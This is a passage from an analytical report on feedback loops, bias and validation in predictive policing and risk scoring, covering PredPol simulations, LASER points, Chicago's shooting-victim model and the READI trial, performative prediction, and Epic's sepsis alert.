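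Ensign and colleagues simulated a version with both features, using estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. Two districts had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so the correct share of patrols for the first district was 56.7%. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved towards always sending the officer to the first district.

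Their correction discards a larger share of the crimes found in the district that police visit more. After finding a crime, the officer draws another ball and records the crime only if the two balls differ in colour. If 90% of the balls are black, the officer keeps only 10% of the crimes found in B but 90% of those found in A. The extra discarding cancels the extra visits, so the new records match the true crime rates, as the last column of the table shows. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

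The correction discards about 83% of discoveries when B gets 90% of the patrols. Weighting each record instead would avoid this loss. Both methods require the police to know how often they went to each place, and the conflicting records of patrol time in Los Angeles show how hard that can be.

Every district must also have some chance of a visit. PredPol, the program that Los Angeles used, picks the squares with the highest forecasts each shift, so most squares get no directed patrols, and weighting the data cannot fill in what those patrols would have found. When Ensign and colleagues tested their correction on PredPol's formula, they chose which district to visit by lottery. The forecasts then fluctuated around the correct ratio but were still noisy.

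### Drug crime in Oakland

The Oakland estimates came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), an earlier study that made feedback loops a public issue. Lum and Isaac wanted to compare police records with a measure of crime that did not come from the police. They chose drug use because a national health survey asks people about it. They combined the 2011 survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents with the same demographic mix as the real city, to estimate how many drug users lived in each small grid square.

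By these estimates, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland and varied mainly with the number of residents. But drug arrests in 2010 clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most people were non-white and on low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times more drug arrests than areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published formula on Oakland's drug crime records for every day of 2011. The formula treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, which are often followed by aftershocks:

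predicted rate in a square = μ + the sum, over past crimes there, of θω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

In the formula, μ is the square's background rate, θ sets how much each recorded crime raises the forecast, and ω sets how quickly that rise fades. The formula uses no information about residents, but Black people would still have been subject to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

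That disparity appeared when the formula ran on the existing records, so it does not depend on a feedback loop. Lum and Isaac simulated the loop separately. Each day they increased the number of crimes observed in the targeted squares by 20%, as if officers had found more because they were there, and fed the extra crimes back into the formula. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted squares grew well beyond the gap in the original run. The 20% was an unmeasured assumption about how patrols behave.

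Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, and that people do not always use drugs at home, where the survey-based estimates placed them. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum and Isaac replied that they had picked drug crime because an independent measure existed. They added that about 65% of the incidents in the police data involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. They also pointed out that the feedback loop does not depend on the estimates of drug use, since extra discoveries would distort even a perfect set of records.

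The simulation covers drug crime, which limits how far its results apply to burglary. Officers find most drug offences themselves, whereas burglary victims usually call the police.

### When victims report the crimes

To see how much those calls help in the urn model, suppose the station also records crimes that residents report in both districts, wherever the officer went that day, and gives reports and discoveries equal weight. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B's share of the patrols would settle at 53.6%, compared with the correct 52.4% and the 100% it would get from discoveries alone. With reports included, the busier of the two Oakland districts would get about 60% instead of the correct 56.7%.

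Ensign and colleagues stress that residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. But an error of one to three percentage points is small, and a police chief would probably not notice it. Defenders of crime forecasts have the better argument here, if residents of both districts report the same share of crimes.

That condition often fails. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues that used an artificial crime dataset for Bogotá. The researchers removed more crimes from districts where victims were less likely to go to the police. Two forecasting methods then predicted too few hotspots in the districts with low reporting, whatever their true crime rates. This bias arises without any feedback from patrols, so using victims' reports to avoid that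 feedback still exposes forecasts to error from uneven reporting.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols using crime records from Baltimore. They compared predictive policing with hot spots policing, an older approach that sends officers to the places with the most past crime. Both produced feedback loops, which amplify whatever pattern the records start with. Predictive policing was more accurate and less biased over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so the comparison might reverse over a longer period. When the simulation used all crimes recorded in 2018 and 2019, PredPol's method and one of the older mapping methods drifted towards sending more officers to White neighbourhoods, contrary to what critics expected.

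### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) looked for bias in real arrests from the Los Angeles trial, which randomly chose the days on which officers got an algorithm's map of 20 target squares and the days on which they got a crime analyst's map. Brantingham and Mohler had helped turn the algorithm into a company, PredPol.

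Across the three police divisions in the trial, the racial mix of arrests was almost the same on analyst days and algorithm days. Black people made up 41% of those arrested and Latino people 45% or 46%. But this comparison could hardly have detected a problem inside the squares, because only 3% of all arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days took place there.

The arrests inside the squares are more informative. The counts below combine the three divisions and adjust for the smaller number of algorithm days in one of them.

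| | Analysts' squares | Algorithm's squares |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crimes | 1,699 | 3,672 |
| Arrests | 169 | 326 |
| Arrests of Black people | 82 (49%) | 182 (56%) |
| Arrests of Latino people | 67 (40%) | 112 (34%) |
| Arrests of white people | 20 (12%) | 32 (10%) |

Arrests nearly doubled in the algorithm's squares, but reported crimes more than doubled, so officers did not make more arrests per crime. The Black share of arrests was seven percentage points higher. After allowing for differences between the divisions, Brantingham and colleagues found that chance could easily explain the change in racial mix (p = 0.40).

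Isaac (2018), who had worked on the Oakland study, disputed this in a dissertation, *Human in the Loop*. Isaac divided the arrests by each group's population and reported a statistically significant increase for Black people only. This adjustment cannot settle the argument, because each group's population is the same on both kinds of day, so dividing by it doesn't change the percentage increase. The raw counts already show increases for Black and Latino people that are too large to be chance. It is much less certain that arrests of Black people rose faster than arrests of others, because there were only 52 arrests of white people in the squares for comparison.

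Isaac's stronger objection is that Brantingham and colleagues counted arrests of every kind, although the algorithm forecast only burglary, car theft and theft from cars. In the Foothill division, more than 41% of arrests were for offences such as loitering and drug possession, and only about 11% were for property crimes. Arrests for loitering could not have fed back into the algorithm's forecasts, which took no account of loitering.

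The trial found no clear sign that patrols directed by the algorithm arrested a different racial mix of people from patrols directed by an analyst, when the inputs were property crimes reported mostly by the public. This comparison would not have revealed a bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased in the first place, and they are more pessimistic about forecasts based on arrests, or on offences that officers can choose to ignore.

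The trial was also badly suited to detecting a feedback loop that builds up over time. Police used the algorithm's maps on some days and the analysts' maps on others, and crimes recorded on both kinds of day went into the same records. Any distortion from an algorithm day could therefore affect the analysts' maps too.

### Points for police contact

Feedback loops can also form around a named person, when a high risk score leads to police contacts that raise the score further. Los Angeles's LASER programme gave people one point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years, and its bulletins were meant to give officers "a list of offenders to proactively seek out".

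Suppose two gang members on probation each have three such contacts, which gives each of them 13 points. Only one place is left on the list, and an analyst gives it to the first man. Officers then stop him once a month for a year and fill out a card each time. If every card earns a point and his earlier contacts still count, he ends up with 25 points, while the second man still has 13. The 12 extra points are more than he would get for two recent arrests for violent crime, which would add ten. His higher score now seems to justify his place on the list, although it comes entirely from the stops officers made after he was listed.

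It is unclear whether every card earned a point. The University of Texas at Austin's *How Bias Sneaks into Big-Data Policing*, which summarises a book by Sarah Brayne, describes a point for every stop that an officer wrote up. Police staff told the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General that only contacts involving a gun counted. Under that rule, if one of the twelve stops involved a gun, the man on the list would gain one point. The department had no written definition, so analysts in different areas may well have counted differently.

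The inspectors' other evidence suggests that the feedback loop was usually weak. Most people on the list had few or no contacts with the police. The database has roughly one stop for every two people on the list, so even if every stop earned a point, the average gain would have been about half a point. Arrests could add five points each, but the inspectors often could not link them to the programme. The loop could not operate in areas that chose people without using the points.

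The average may hide a few people who stayed on the list because officers kept stopping them, most likely in the area where officers were told to seek daily contact. For most people on the list, the programme did too little to create a feedback loop.

### Suspects from Chicago's list

In Chicago, the pilot list more likely affected the data through arrests for shootings, if officers used it to find suspects, as Saunders and colleagues thought possible.

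Suppose there are 1,000 people on a list and 1,000 similar people who are not on it, and each group commits 20 shootings in a year. Detectives normally make an arrest in a quarter of shootings, so they would arrest five people from each group. Now suppose they check the list after every shooting and, as a result, solve half of the shootings by people on it. They would then arrest ten people from the list and still five from the other group. A study that counted arrests would wrongly conclude that people on the list were twice as likely to shoot someone, even if every arrest was correct.

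The arrests for shootings in the pilot fit this explanation, but there were too few of them to confirm it.

Later versions of the list counted arrests for violence and weapons as inputs, so someone arrested after detectives found them through the list could have received a higher score at the next update. These versions also tried to predict who would shoot someone or be shot, and police usually have to identify a shooter before the records can show who it was. The pilot version was less exposed to this problem because it predicted who would be killed. But arresting a person on the list together with a friend still created a new link between them, which would raise the friend's score if the person on the list was later murdered.

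The harsher charges that people could face after a warning visit would have the opposite effect. A longer sentence would keep them in prison, where they could not shoot anyone or be shot, so the original forecast would look too high. Acting on the list could therefore produce both data that support its forecasts and data that contradict them.

### When a prediction helps to cause its outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave these problems a general mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the predicted outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

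In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model settings, written θ, that give the smallest average error on a fixed distribution of data. If predictions are performative, the distribution depends on which model is in use, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as D(θ). The quantity to minimise is the "performative risk":

PR(θ) = the average error of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so refitting it on those data gives the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. "Performative Prediction" shows with a biased-coin example that the stable and optimal models can differ. Here is a version with a bank.

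Suppose 70% of one group of borrowers would default if the bank ignored their scores. For each percentage point its prediction is above 50%, the bank charges them more, which raises their true risk of default by 0.2 points.

| Step | Bank's prediction | Defaults that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to old records | 70% | 74% |
| After refitting once | 74% | 74.8% |
| After refitting twice | 74.8% | 74.96% |
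| Stable point | 75% | 75% |

At the stable point, an accuracy study would show perfect calibration. The bank predicts that 75% of these borrowers will default, and 75% do. Nothing in its records distinguishes them from a group whose risk was always 75%, although the bank's interest rates raised their risk by five percentage points. To detect that effect, an auditor would need to compare them with similar borrowers whose interest rates did not depend on the score.

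The optimal model minimises the average squared error while allowing for the bank's own influence. If a second group with a 30% risk responds in the mirror-image way, this model predicts a risk of about 83% for the risky group, and about 77% of the group then default. The model overstates that group's risk but has a smaller average error than the model at the stable point, because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) reports an extreme case from simulations on real credit data. When the simulated influence was strong, one method reached an accuracy of up to 100% by predicting a label that its own influence then made certain.

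A prediction can also reduce the risk it forecasts. If the bank responded to a high score by making repayments cheaper, and this lowered the risk by the same 0.2 points, the stable prediction would be 66.7% instead of 75%. The forecast would again be calibrated, and someone reading the records would not see that the cheaper repayments had prevented some defaults.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting settles at a stable point if the error measure is mathematically well behaved and a small change in the model does not change the data too much. Otherwise, refitting may never settle. Their framework also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data. Criminal records don't meet this assumption, because someone arrested as a result of last year's list still has the arrest on file this year.

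### Measured loops and simulated ones

To measure a feedback loop in a working system, researchers need to know what would have happened in the same places if nobody had acted on the prediction. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found a suitable comparison in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, where police used PredPol to choose 24 squares per district for each shift.

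On November 20, 2019, the police added home and business burglaries to the crimes used for the daytime forecasts. This changed which squares appeared on officers' maps, but the software kept picking squares by the old method in the background. Jabri could therefore compare squares that officers saw before the change with squares that the old method picked afterwards, which officers never saw.

Sending officers to a square reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 squares. Jabri found no evidence that the crime moved to neighbouring squares. Recorded traffic incidents may have risen, though the evidence for this was weaker, presumably because officers in the area stopped more drivers. The gap in arrests between Black and white people also widened. For serious violent crime it widened because arrests of white people fell, and for traffic incidents probably because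 arrests of Black people rose.

The two effects on the records imply feedback loops in opposite directions, and Jabri concludes that the direction depends on which crimes go into the prediction. The forecasts used serious crimes such as robbery and car theft, so patrols would reduce the number of these crimes on record and lower later forecasts for the same square. The effect would be small, since a square that appeared on the map for every day shift for a year would have about one fewer recorded crime. If the forecasts had used traffic incidents, patrols would have added to the records and raised the forecasts.

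Studies of feedback differ in how much they observed and how much they assumed.

| Study | Starting data | Effect of patrols on records | Effect on later forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac | Oakland police records | Assumed to be 20% more crimes | Simulated |
| Ensign and colleagues | Oakland police records and estimated drug use | Assumed | Proved for the urn, simulated for PredPol |
| Semsar and colleagues | Baltimore police records | Simulated | Simulated |
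| Brantingham and colleagues | Los Angeles crimes and arrests | Measured for arrests | Not tested |
| Jabri | Records from the unnamed jurisdiction | Measured for crimes and arrests | Inferred |

The last column contains no measurements. Good evidence shows that patrols change what police record, at least in Jabri's jurisdiction, and there is a proof that such changes can create a runaway feedback loop under simple assumptions. But none of these studies followed a working system through several rounds of retraining to see whether its forecasts became less accurate.

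Work from 2025 and 2026 has added mostly theory and simulation. *FairSense* (2025), a method for checking how a system's fairness changes over time, includes a policing example in which all the crimes are simulated. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lender whose high interest rates drive away the safest borrowers, so each new model learns from a riskier group. Such simulations can show which assumptions produce a feedback loop, but not how strong the loop is in a particular city.

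*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) deals with cases in which the chance of an outcome depends on both a person's characteristics and the prediction about that person. It proposes intervening to detect the prediction's effect. Records alone are not enough for an auditor to detect that effect, because people with different predictions usually have different characteristics too.

Police departments could easily run an intervention on place-based forecasts. Jabri's comparison was possible only because PredPol happened to keep producing forecasts that officers never saw. A department could deliberately withhold forecasts by leaving a random tenth of the forecast squares off its maps each day and recording what happened there. Crimes that residents reported in those squares would show how accurate the forecasts were without the influence of directed patrols. The department could also retrain its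 model on data from those squares. Withholding the forecasts would mean sending fewer patrols to some places where the department expected crime.

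## A Chicago model checked against shootings rather than arrests

Feedback loops and biased arrest records do the most damage when an outcome is recorded only because an official acted. To forecast gun violence in Chicago, Heller and colleagues chose an outcome that depends much less on officials. Their model predicts who will be shot rather than whom police will arrest for the shooting.

### Why gunshot wounds are easier to count

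In the first half of the 2010s, Chicago police made an arrest in fewer than half of homicides and fewer than one in ten non-fatal shootings. A model fitted to those arrests would learn from a small and possibly unrepresentative group of shooters, and no test could show how well it predicted the rest. Gunshot victims are much more likely to be recorded, because killings nearly always come to police attention and Illinois law requires healthcare providers to report firearm injuries. Some victims may avoid hospital for fear of the police, but in surveys almost all jail inmates who had been shot said they had sought medical care.

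Heller and colleagues looked for missing victims partly by comparing the police totals with those of the Gun Violence Archive, which independently collects reports of shootings. The archive counted 2,906 victims in 2018 and the police counted 2,876. In 2019 the totals differed by only two. This agreement is weaker evidence that the police data are complete than it looks, because the archive relies on police and news reports, so a shooting that nobody reported would be missing from both.

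The other check used the share of recorded victims who die, which rises when police miss non-fatal shootings. That share is about 22% nationally but was between 14% and 18% in Chicago from 2014 to 2019, which suggests that Chicago police miss relatively few survivors. This assumes that gunshot wounds are equally deadly everywhere.

A recent study gives some reason to doubt that assumption. *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago* (Hecke, 2026) reports on a working paper about the city's network of microphones, which detected gunfire and alerted police. The researchers estimate that the alerts may have prevented about 49 deaths a year by getting officers to victims sooner, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Adding 49 deaths to the totals for 2018 and 2019 would raise Chicago's rate to between 18% and 19%, still below the national rate. The microphones may also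 have led police to shootings that would otherwise have gone unreported, which would make the records more complete in some neighbourhoods than in others.

Enforcement can change who gets shot, for instance by putting people at high risk in prison, even if it hardly affects which shooting victims get counted. Heller and colleagues therefore describe their predictions as estimates of risk under existing levels of imprisonment and intervention.

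### A test on later shootings

Heller and colleagues trained the model on the records of 643,975 people. It uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They divided the records into four periods by date. For each period, they calculated the inputs from earlier records only and noted who was shot in the next 18 months. They fitted the model to the first two periods and used the third to choose its settings. They tested it on the fourth, which began on April 1, 2018, and included 327,181 people.

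Heller and colleagues split their data by date rather than by picking people at random. A random split could put one of two friends shot in the same gunfight in the training data and the other in the test data, so the model would be tested on a shooting that was also in its training data. Splitting by date still allows the same person to appear in an early period and in the test, so they also refitted the model without anyone from the test group. Among the 4,244 people with the highest scores from the refitted model, 476 became victims, compared with 486 under the original model.

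Of the 500 people with the highest scores, 83 were shot within 18 months, or 16.6%. Sampling error alone could put the figure anywhere from about 13% to 20%. The rate was 0.9% among everyone with a score and 0.16% in the whole city, so the top 500 were 106 times as likely to be shot as the average resident. (An abstract of the 2022 draft, which still circulates, has Heller and colleagues' older figures of 13% and 130 times.)

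The list was much better at finding people in danger than at covering the city's shooting victims. The top 500 included only 2% of the 4,244 people shot over those 18 months. A third of the victims, 1,417 people, had no score because they had too little contact with the police.

Heller and colleagues tested their own model, so this was not an audit. An outsider would need the same police records to repeat it.

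### Expected and actual victims by race

Four times as many Black people as white people have scores, although each group makes up about a third of the city. Adding up the predicted probabilities for everyone in a group gives the number of victims the model predicted for that group. If heavier policing had inflated Black people's scores, the model would have predicted more Black victims than there were.

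| Group | People with scores | Victims expected | People shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 200,186 | 2,209 | 2,438 |
| Hispanic | 68,916 | 386 | 347 |
| White | 49,717 | 53 | 38 |
| All, including others | 327,181 | 2,658 | 2,827 |

The model slightly underestimated the risk of Black people and overestimated that of the other two groups, the reverse of what critics of police data would expect. Among Black people with scores, 1.2% were shot, compared with an average prediction of 1.1%. An appendix table in the paper gives 1.7% instead of 1.2%, which makes the error look much larger, but that figure appears to count all the city's Black victims, including those without scores.

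A model with biased inputs can still produce accurate group averages if it learns from actual shootings. If police arrest Black men for behaviour they would overlook in others, an arrest is a weaker sign of risk for a Black man, and the model can give it less weight. But it may rank people wrongly within a group. For instance, if officers patrol one Black neighbourhood more heavily than another for reasons that do not appear in the data, two men at equal risk could get different scores.

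Accuracy on average also doesn't show who would be offered help. The 4,244 people with the highest scores included 3,868 Black men, 370 Hispanic men, five white men and one woman, yet about 13% of the people shot in the city were women. Heller and colleagues suggest that shootings by partners may be harder to predict from police data. They don't claim that offering services only to people above a cutoff would be fair.

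### Removing what the police put in

Heller and colleagues refitted the model without some of its inputs to see how much it relied on them.

| Inputs | Shot among the top 500 | Shot among the top 4,244 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,411 | 83 | 486 |
| All except race | 83 | 501 |
| All except the person's own arrests | 67 | 432 |
| All except own arrests and associates' records | 63 | 383 |
| Only age, sex, race and location | 65 | 338 |
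| Ten inputs in a simple linear regression | 63 | 419 |

Leaving out race made no real difference. Without a person's own arrests, the model lost 54 of the 486 victims, so arrests do help predict danger, even if police make them unevenly. A model without arrests or associates, limited to personal characteristics, location and past reports of being a crime victim, still found 79% as many victims as the full model.

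The police still influenced these tests, because people were scored only if they had a recent arrest or two recent reports as a victim, whichever inputs the model used. A regression with ten inputs did nearly as well as the full model, much as a two-input formula nearly matched COMPAS. A city without machine-learning staff could get most of the benefit from a formula that a caseworker can read.

### Jobs and therapy for the people at risk

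READI Chicago, the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative, offered men at high risk of gun violence an 18-month job and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts that lead them to act. The model's 18-month window matches the length of the programme. According to the National League of Cities, men entered the trial through an algorithm, outreach workers, or prison and jail staff. The algorithm was closely related to the shooting model and did not use race.

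*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a lottery that decided which of 2,456 men got an offer. Men who did not get one could use any other services, according to the National Criminal Justice Association. Two of the model's developers, Heller and Kapustin, also worked on the trial.

Good predictions let researchers run a trial like this with fewer people. Heller and colleagues calculated that researchers would need 680 people from the top 1% of scores to detect a programme that halved the risk of being shot, but 1,092 from the next 1%.

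The men who received no offer provide a check on the referrals, because the programme could not have affected their outcomes. Over 20 months, they had 11.4 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men, compared with 4.1 per 100 men aged 18 to 34 in the same neighbourhoods. The 11.4 figure combines all three referral routes, so it does not measure the algorithm alone.

Before the trial, the researchers committed to judging READI by an index that weights three measures equally: being shot or killed, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violent crimes (UChicago Crime Lab, 2023). About 55% of the men offered the programme started it. After 20 months, there was no statistically significant change in the index.

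Arrests for shootings and homicides, one part of the index, did fall. Men who took part had 2.2 fewer per 100 participants, a drop of 65%. In their January 2023 draft, Bhatt and colleagues called a nearly identical estimate "suggestive", with a p-value of 0.15, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. If the lottery split the men evenly, the drop amounts to only about 15 arrests.

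Two of the three measures are arrests, so the trial partly relied on the kind of outcome the model was built to avoid. Because police solve so few shootings, fifteen fewer arrests could reflect many more than fifteen prevented shootings, but the difference could also be due to chance. Early figures in Results for America's *READI Chicago* show 19% fewer shooting and homicide victimisations. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size could not distinguish that reduction from chance.

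### Which referrals benefited

The results were much better for men whom outreach workers had referred. Bhatt and colleagues found that these men's arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and their victimisations by 43%. Both results remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons. The victimisation result matters more because it does not depend on detectives solving cases.

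The benefit was concentrated among men whom outreach workers referred and the algorithm also rated as high risk. Outreach workers seemed to pick men who were likely to accept the offer, and some of those men were in less danger. Heller and colleagues conclude that the model complemented the workers' judgement. That is plausible, but it rests on a subgroup of a subgroup in a trial with no clear overall effect. A new trial could test it by holding a lottery only among men whom both methods select. Men referred by the algorithm alone responded less, so READI is not evidence that a city should let a model make all its referrals.

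For *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (2025), Grewal, Kang and colleagues interviewed 99 current and former participants in 2022 and watched 57 therapy sessions. They note that job programmes alone did not reduce violence in earlier research, which suggests that the therapy matters. The interviews cannot measure the programme's effect, because outreach workers helped find the former participants, probably favouring men who had stayed in touch, and only seven of the people interviewed had not taken part in READI.

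*Gun Violence Exposure and the Perceived Need to Carry a Firearm*, a 2026 paper, describes a similar contrast in another Chicago outreach programme. People who completed it were 73% less likely to be arrested for a violent crime, but taking part was not associated with a lower risk of being shot. Those who completed it may already have been unusually motivated. Still, a programme can perhaps change people's behaviour faster than it can protect them from others.

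### Objections to a list of likely victims

Of the 500 people ranked at highest risk, 417 were not shot during the 18 months. Heller and colleagues accept that error rate for social services because they value preventing a gunshot injury at about $2.3 million, based on a survey of what people would pay to reduce gun violence. At that value, a programme that halved the risk of the top 500 would be worth up to $190,900 per person.

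READI cost about $23,000 per participant a year, according to Results for America, or roughly $34,500 for 18 months. It would pay for itself if it prevented about 1.5 shootings per 100 participants, a cut of around 13% from the rate among men who were not offered the program. The trial was too small to detect a benefit of that size.

A more serious danger is that police could use the list to look for suspects, as they may have done with Chicago's pilot list. Of the top 500 people, 32 were arrested for a shooting during the test period. That is only about 6%, but it is some 30 times the rate among everyone with a score, so a detective might be tempted to use the list. Heller and colleagues respond that nobody can tell how well the model identifies shooters, since most shooters are never caught, and that a prediction alone may not legally justify a stop or an arrest.

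Under an agreement in READI, the researchers gave community organisations only publicly available information about the men and gave law enforcement none. That agreement, rather than anything in the model, protected the men. The police department's own list was also supposed to connect people with services, and the department still has records that someone could use to build another list.

The objection that the model relies on police records is harder to answer, because a third of all victims have no score. Heller and colleagues agree that cities need other ways to find these people. They add that refusing to use the predictions also has drawbacks, because outreach workers miss people they do not know and organisations have reasons to choose clients who are easy to reach. This is a good argument for adding an algorithm to the existing ways of finding people, but not for replacing them.

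The accuracy figures are also becoming dated. The test period ended in 2019, and the city had 416 homicides in 2025, the fewest in six decades, according to WTTW News' *Community Violence Intervention Investments Have Helped Reverse Chicago's Shooting, Homicide Trends*. If shootings fell by a third and the model still found the same share of victims, about 11% of the 500 people it ranked highest would be shot, instead of 17%.

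## What the audits imply for testing other high-stakes AI predictions

Most of the failures that auditors found were ordinary mistakes. Programmers swapped OxRec's formulas, Chicago let its scores expire, and analysts in Los Angeles counted points by different rules. Hospitals, schools and border agencies can make the same mistakes when they act on predictions about individuals. Many of these mistakes are easy to catch, but it is harder to find out whether acting on the predictions helps anyone.

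### Test the program that staff are using

An accuracy study is evidence about one version of a score. An agency can keep that evidence current by storing the model version and inputs with every score. It can also calculate scores for everyone with each new version, without showing them to staff, and compare them with the old version's scores for the same people. If outcomes take 18 months to arrive, as they did for Chicago's forecasts, the agency can instead test the new version on old records, using only what was on file at the time.

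Accuracy can also change when nobody has edited the program. California requires a new check at least every three years, but an agency also needs one whenever it extends a tool to people unlike those in the original data. The Dutch probation service, for example, applied weights derived from data on Swedish prisoners to people whom no court had convicted.

Someone outside the programming team should also recalculate a sample of scores from the raw records. If a fault changes one score in five, a check of 20 randomly chosen scores has about a 1% chance (0.8^20) of missing it. If a fault changes one score in 200, a check of 200 scores would miss it about 37% of the time. To catch rare errors, an agency needs a second program that recalculates every score.

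This check has to start from the raw records because the database inputs may be wrong or incomplete, as with the missing ages in Chicago. It also requires the formula, so nobody outside equivant could do it for COMPAS. An agency that buys a commercial model should therefore insist on a contract that gives it the right to run the check.

### Decide what counts as success before looking

The Los Angeles police never settled whether an arrest meant that LASER had worked or failed. Before scoring anyone, an agency should write down whom it will score, what staff will do about a high score, which event counts as the outcome, and what result would make it drop the tool. Coston and colleagues want this planning to include whether to build the model at all. They offer questions for that decision based on validity theory, the study of whether a test measures what its users think it measures.

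A written plan also stops people from picking the most flattering result later. READI's researchers had committed to an index of three measures, so they could not present the fall in arrests for shootings as the trial's main finding.

People who neither see the score nor act on it should record the outcome. Suppose a child-protection agency scores families on the risk of serious harm. If it counts removals of children as the outcome, the caseworkers who read the score also decide the outcome, so a high score can lead to a removal that then counts as a correct prediction. Hospital records of injuries would be better, because doctors make them without seeing the score. Heller and colleagues chose gunshot wounds over arrests for a similar reason. Where no separate record exists, the agency can ask reviewers to judge a sample of cases from files that omit the scores.

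The agency also needs to log what the official intended before seeing the score, what they decided afterwards, what action followed, and what happened to the person. Without a record of the action, nobody can tell whether a flagged person stayed safe because the action helped or because the flag was wrong.

### The price of an untouched comparison group

To learn what would have happened without the score, an agency has to leave some people out. But if the predictions are right and the response works, some of those people will come to harm that officials could have prevented.

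How much harm a lottery does depends on how scarce the help is. In the invented city, caseworkers can visit 1,000 people. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 highest scorers and 30 of the next 1,000 would be shot without visits, and that visits halve the risk. Visiting the top 1,000 prevents 25 shootings. If the city instead draws 1,000 names by lottery from the top 2,000, the visits prevent about 20. The lottery leads to about five more shootings, but the city has roughly a 75% chance of detecting the effect of the visits. If visits cut the risk by only a fifth, the lottery leads to about two more shootings, and the city has only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the effect.

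A trial that is too small is therefore hard to defend, since people go without help and the city learns little. Several cities could pool their lotteries, or one city could run its lottery for years. The city also has to weigh the five shootings against the possibility that the visits do nothing or cause harm, in which case the people left out lose nothing. If the city has room for everyone, it can visit people in random order and compare those visited early with those still waiting.

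Where a high score leads to surveillance or detention, people left out of these measures benefit, and the risk falls on possible victims. It may also seem unfair to treat two defendants with the same record differently by chance. The trials in Dane County and Utah avoided most of this difficulty by withholding only the score, while judges still decided every case, as before.

Another design randomises officials instead of the people they deal with. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for medical models, with some clinicians getting access to the predictions and others not. In a court, randomising judges would stop a judge from applying what they learned from scores to cases without one. This carry-over may have made the Dane County result less clear.

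### Epic's sepsis alert

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the researchers who published the AUC of 0.63 in 2021 described their study as the first independent validation.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Its counts show more than its AUC about what the alert did for patients. The software raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and about one in eight of these, 843, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis. In most of the 843, doctors had given prompt antibiotics anyway. The alerts identified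 only 183 patients with sepsis who did not get prompt antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic's figures differed from the Michigan result partly because the two analyses defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so some high scores will have come after a doctor had noticed the problem.

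Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and got an AUC of 0.65.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, a machine-learning model that each hospital can adjust to its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 visits and stays in four health systems.

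| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

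These AUCs are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported. The old version reached only 0.65 to 0.84 when run silently on the same patients, so the revision was an improvement. The cutoffs also show why each hospital needs its own test. If Michigan copied Emory's cutoff of 37, it would miss far more than 40% of its cases.

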